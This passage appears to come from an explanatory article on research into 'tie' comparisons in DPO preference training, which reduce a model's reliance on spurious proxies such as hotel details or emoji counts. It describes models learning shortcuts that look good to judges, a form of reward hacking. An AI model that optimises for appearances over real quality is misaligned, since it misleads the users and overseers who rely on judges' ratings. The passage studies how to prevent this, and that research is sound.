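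They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with LoRA. In one task, the model chose between hotels whose quality depended on price, distance, star rating and random variation. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, usually went along with quality in training and against it in testing. Test accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In the other task, the safer response usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in testing. Test accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties.

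A model could also do well on these reversed tests by learning the opposite shortcut, so the researchers checked accuracy on data where the proxies were uninformative. In the linear model, 100 selected ties raised this accuracy from 71.0% to 80.2%, compared with 77.1% for random ties. Even with all 500 available ties, accuracy on data like the training set fell only slightly, from 86.0% to 84.2%.

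In the linear model, as in the networks covered by Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem, the loss has a single minimum. Ties move that minimum, but changing the optimizer can't. Moya, Matlia and colleagues found that training the linear model from different starting points changed accuracy by less than a hundred-millionth of a percentage point. But that model had only 20 weights and 1,000 comparisons. A language model has far more weights than comparisons, so the optimizer could matter. In their small neural network, changing the starting weights altered average accuracy by less than half a point, though they used the same optimization procedure each time.

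Using ties also requires more knowledge than switching optimizers. In these experiments, the researchers knew the proxies and could alter them without changing quality. In practice, the people who judge ties may share the bias that the ties are meant to remove. An exchange in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first of the two papers, considers judges who can tell only whether a response looks good after careful inspection. Ties could then reduce the model's reliance on what looks good at a glance, but couldn't take it beyond what the careful judges can see. Ties can target a proxy whether it is the stronger or the weaker feature. A developer can switch optimizers without identifying any proxy, but whether that helps depends on which kind of feature the proxy is.
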